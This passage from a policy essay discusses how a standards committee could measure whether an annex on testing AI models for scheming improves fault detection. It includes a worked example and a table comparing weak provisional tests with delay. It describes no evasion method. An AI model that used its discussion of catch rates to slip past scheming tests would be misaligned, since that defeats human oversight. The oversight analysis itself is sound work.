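A committee that counted downloads or certificates would learn how widely companies use the annex, but not whether they catch more faults. Lane also points out that low use is ambiguous. Companies may not have heard of a standard, or it may not suit its purpose, and publicity can fix only the first problem.

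She recommends measuring before and after publication and comparing organisations that the standard affected with others that it didn't. The simplest calculation is:

effect = (change among users of the standard) − (change among others)

Suppose developers who adopt the annex go from catching 50% of planted faults to catching 70%, while other developers go from 50% to 65%. The annex then seems to have added only 5 of those 20 percentage points, because testing was improving anyway. Even the 5 points could be misleading if more careful developers were more likely to adopt the annex.

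There are few leading developers, so comparing those that adopt the annex with those that don't would give only weak evidence of its effect. If a law made them all adopt it at once, the comparison would be almost impossible. The best time to measure the effect may therefore be while the text is still voluntary, and a committee should collect baseline figures before publishing it.

Lane suggests first studying whether an evaluation is feasible. Randomised trials can be extremely expensive, whereas evaluations that use existing data can cost much less. She mentions a US task force that proposed spending $5 million a year to evaluate a research programme with a six-year budget of $2.6 billion, or about 1% of the total. A committee could keep costs down by using catch rates that laboratories already have to report.

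### Weighing delay against error

A hypothetical example shows when a weak provisional test would help. Suppose 40% of developers test for scheming, and their tests catch 60% of planted faults. If all developers have the same number of faulty models, testing catches 40% × 60% = 24% of the faults. A committee then publishes an easier test, and the share of developers who test rises to 90%. If they all use the easier test, it must catch more than about 27% of the faults in the models it is used on to improve on the original 24% overall.

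| What happens after publication | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The new test catches 30% of faults, and everyone switches to it. | 90% × 30% = 27% |
| It catches 30%, but developers with better tests keep them. | 24% + (50% × 30%) = 39% |
| It catches 40%, and everyone switches to it. | 90% × 40% = 36% |
| It catches 20%, and everyone switches to it. | 90% × 20% = 18% |

Publishing the weakest test is worse than publishing nothing. But if developers keep their better tests, a test that catches 30% of faults does more good than one that catches 40% and replaces everything else. A committee could therefore gain more by adding a clause against dropping better tests than by spending another year improving its own test. The clause wouldn't be binding in an informative annex, so its effect would depend on the customers and auditors who use the text.

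The calculation leaves out how long an error lasts. The loss is small if the committee can withdraw the weakest test after six months, but if a harmonised standard keeps that test in use for several years, the loss continues and developers have less reason to look for something better. Waiting also does harm every year, because developers who would have started testing don't.

The harm from having no standard is easier to see than the harm from having a flawed one. European companies could complain about the expense of having no standard, and legislators recorded that burden in the amended AI Act. If a scheming test passed a dangerous model, nobody would complain, at least until the model did some harm. A committee that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to publish too early and correct too late, unless it has already decided how low a catch rate or how high a false alarm rate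 would make it withdraw the text.
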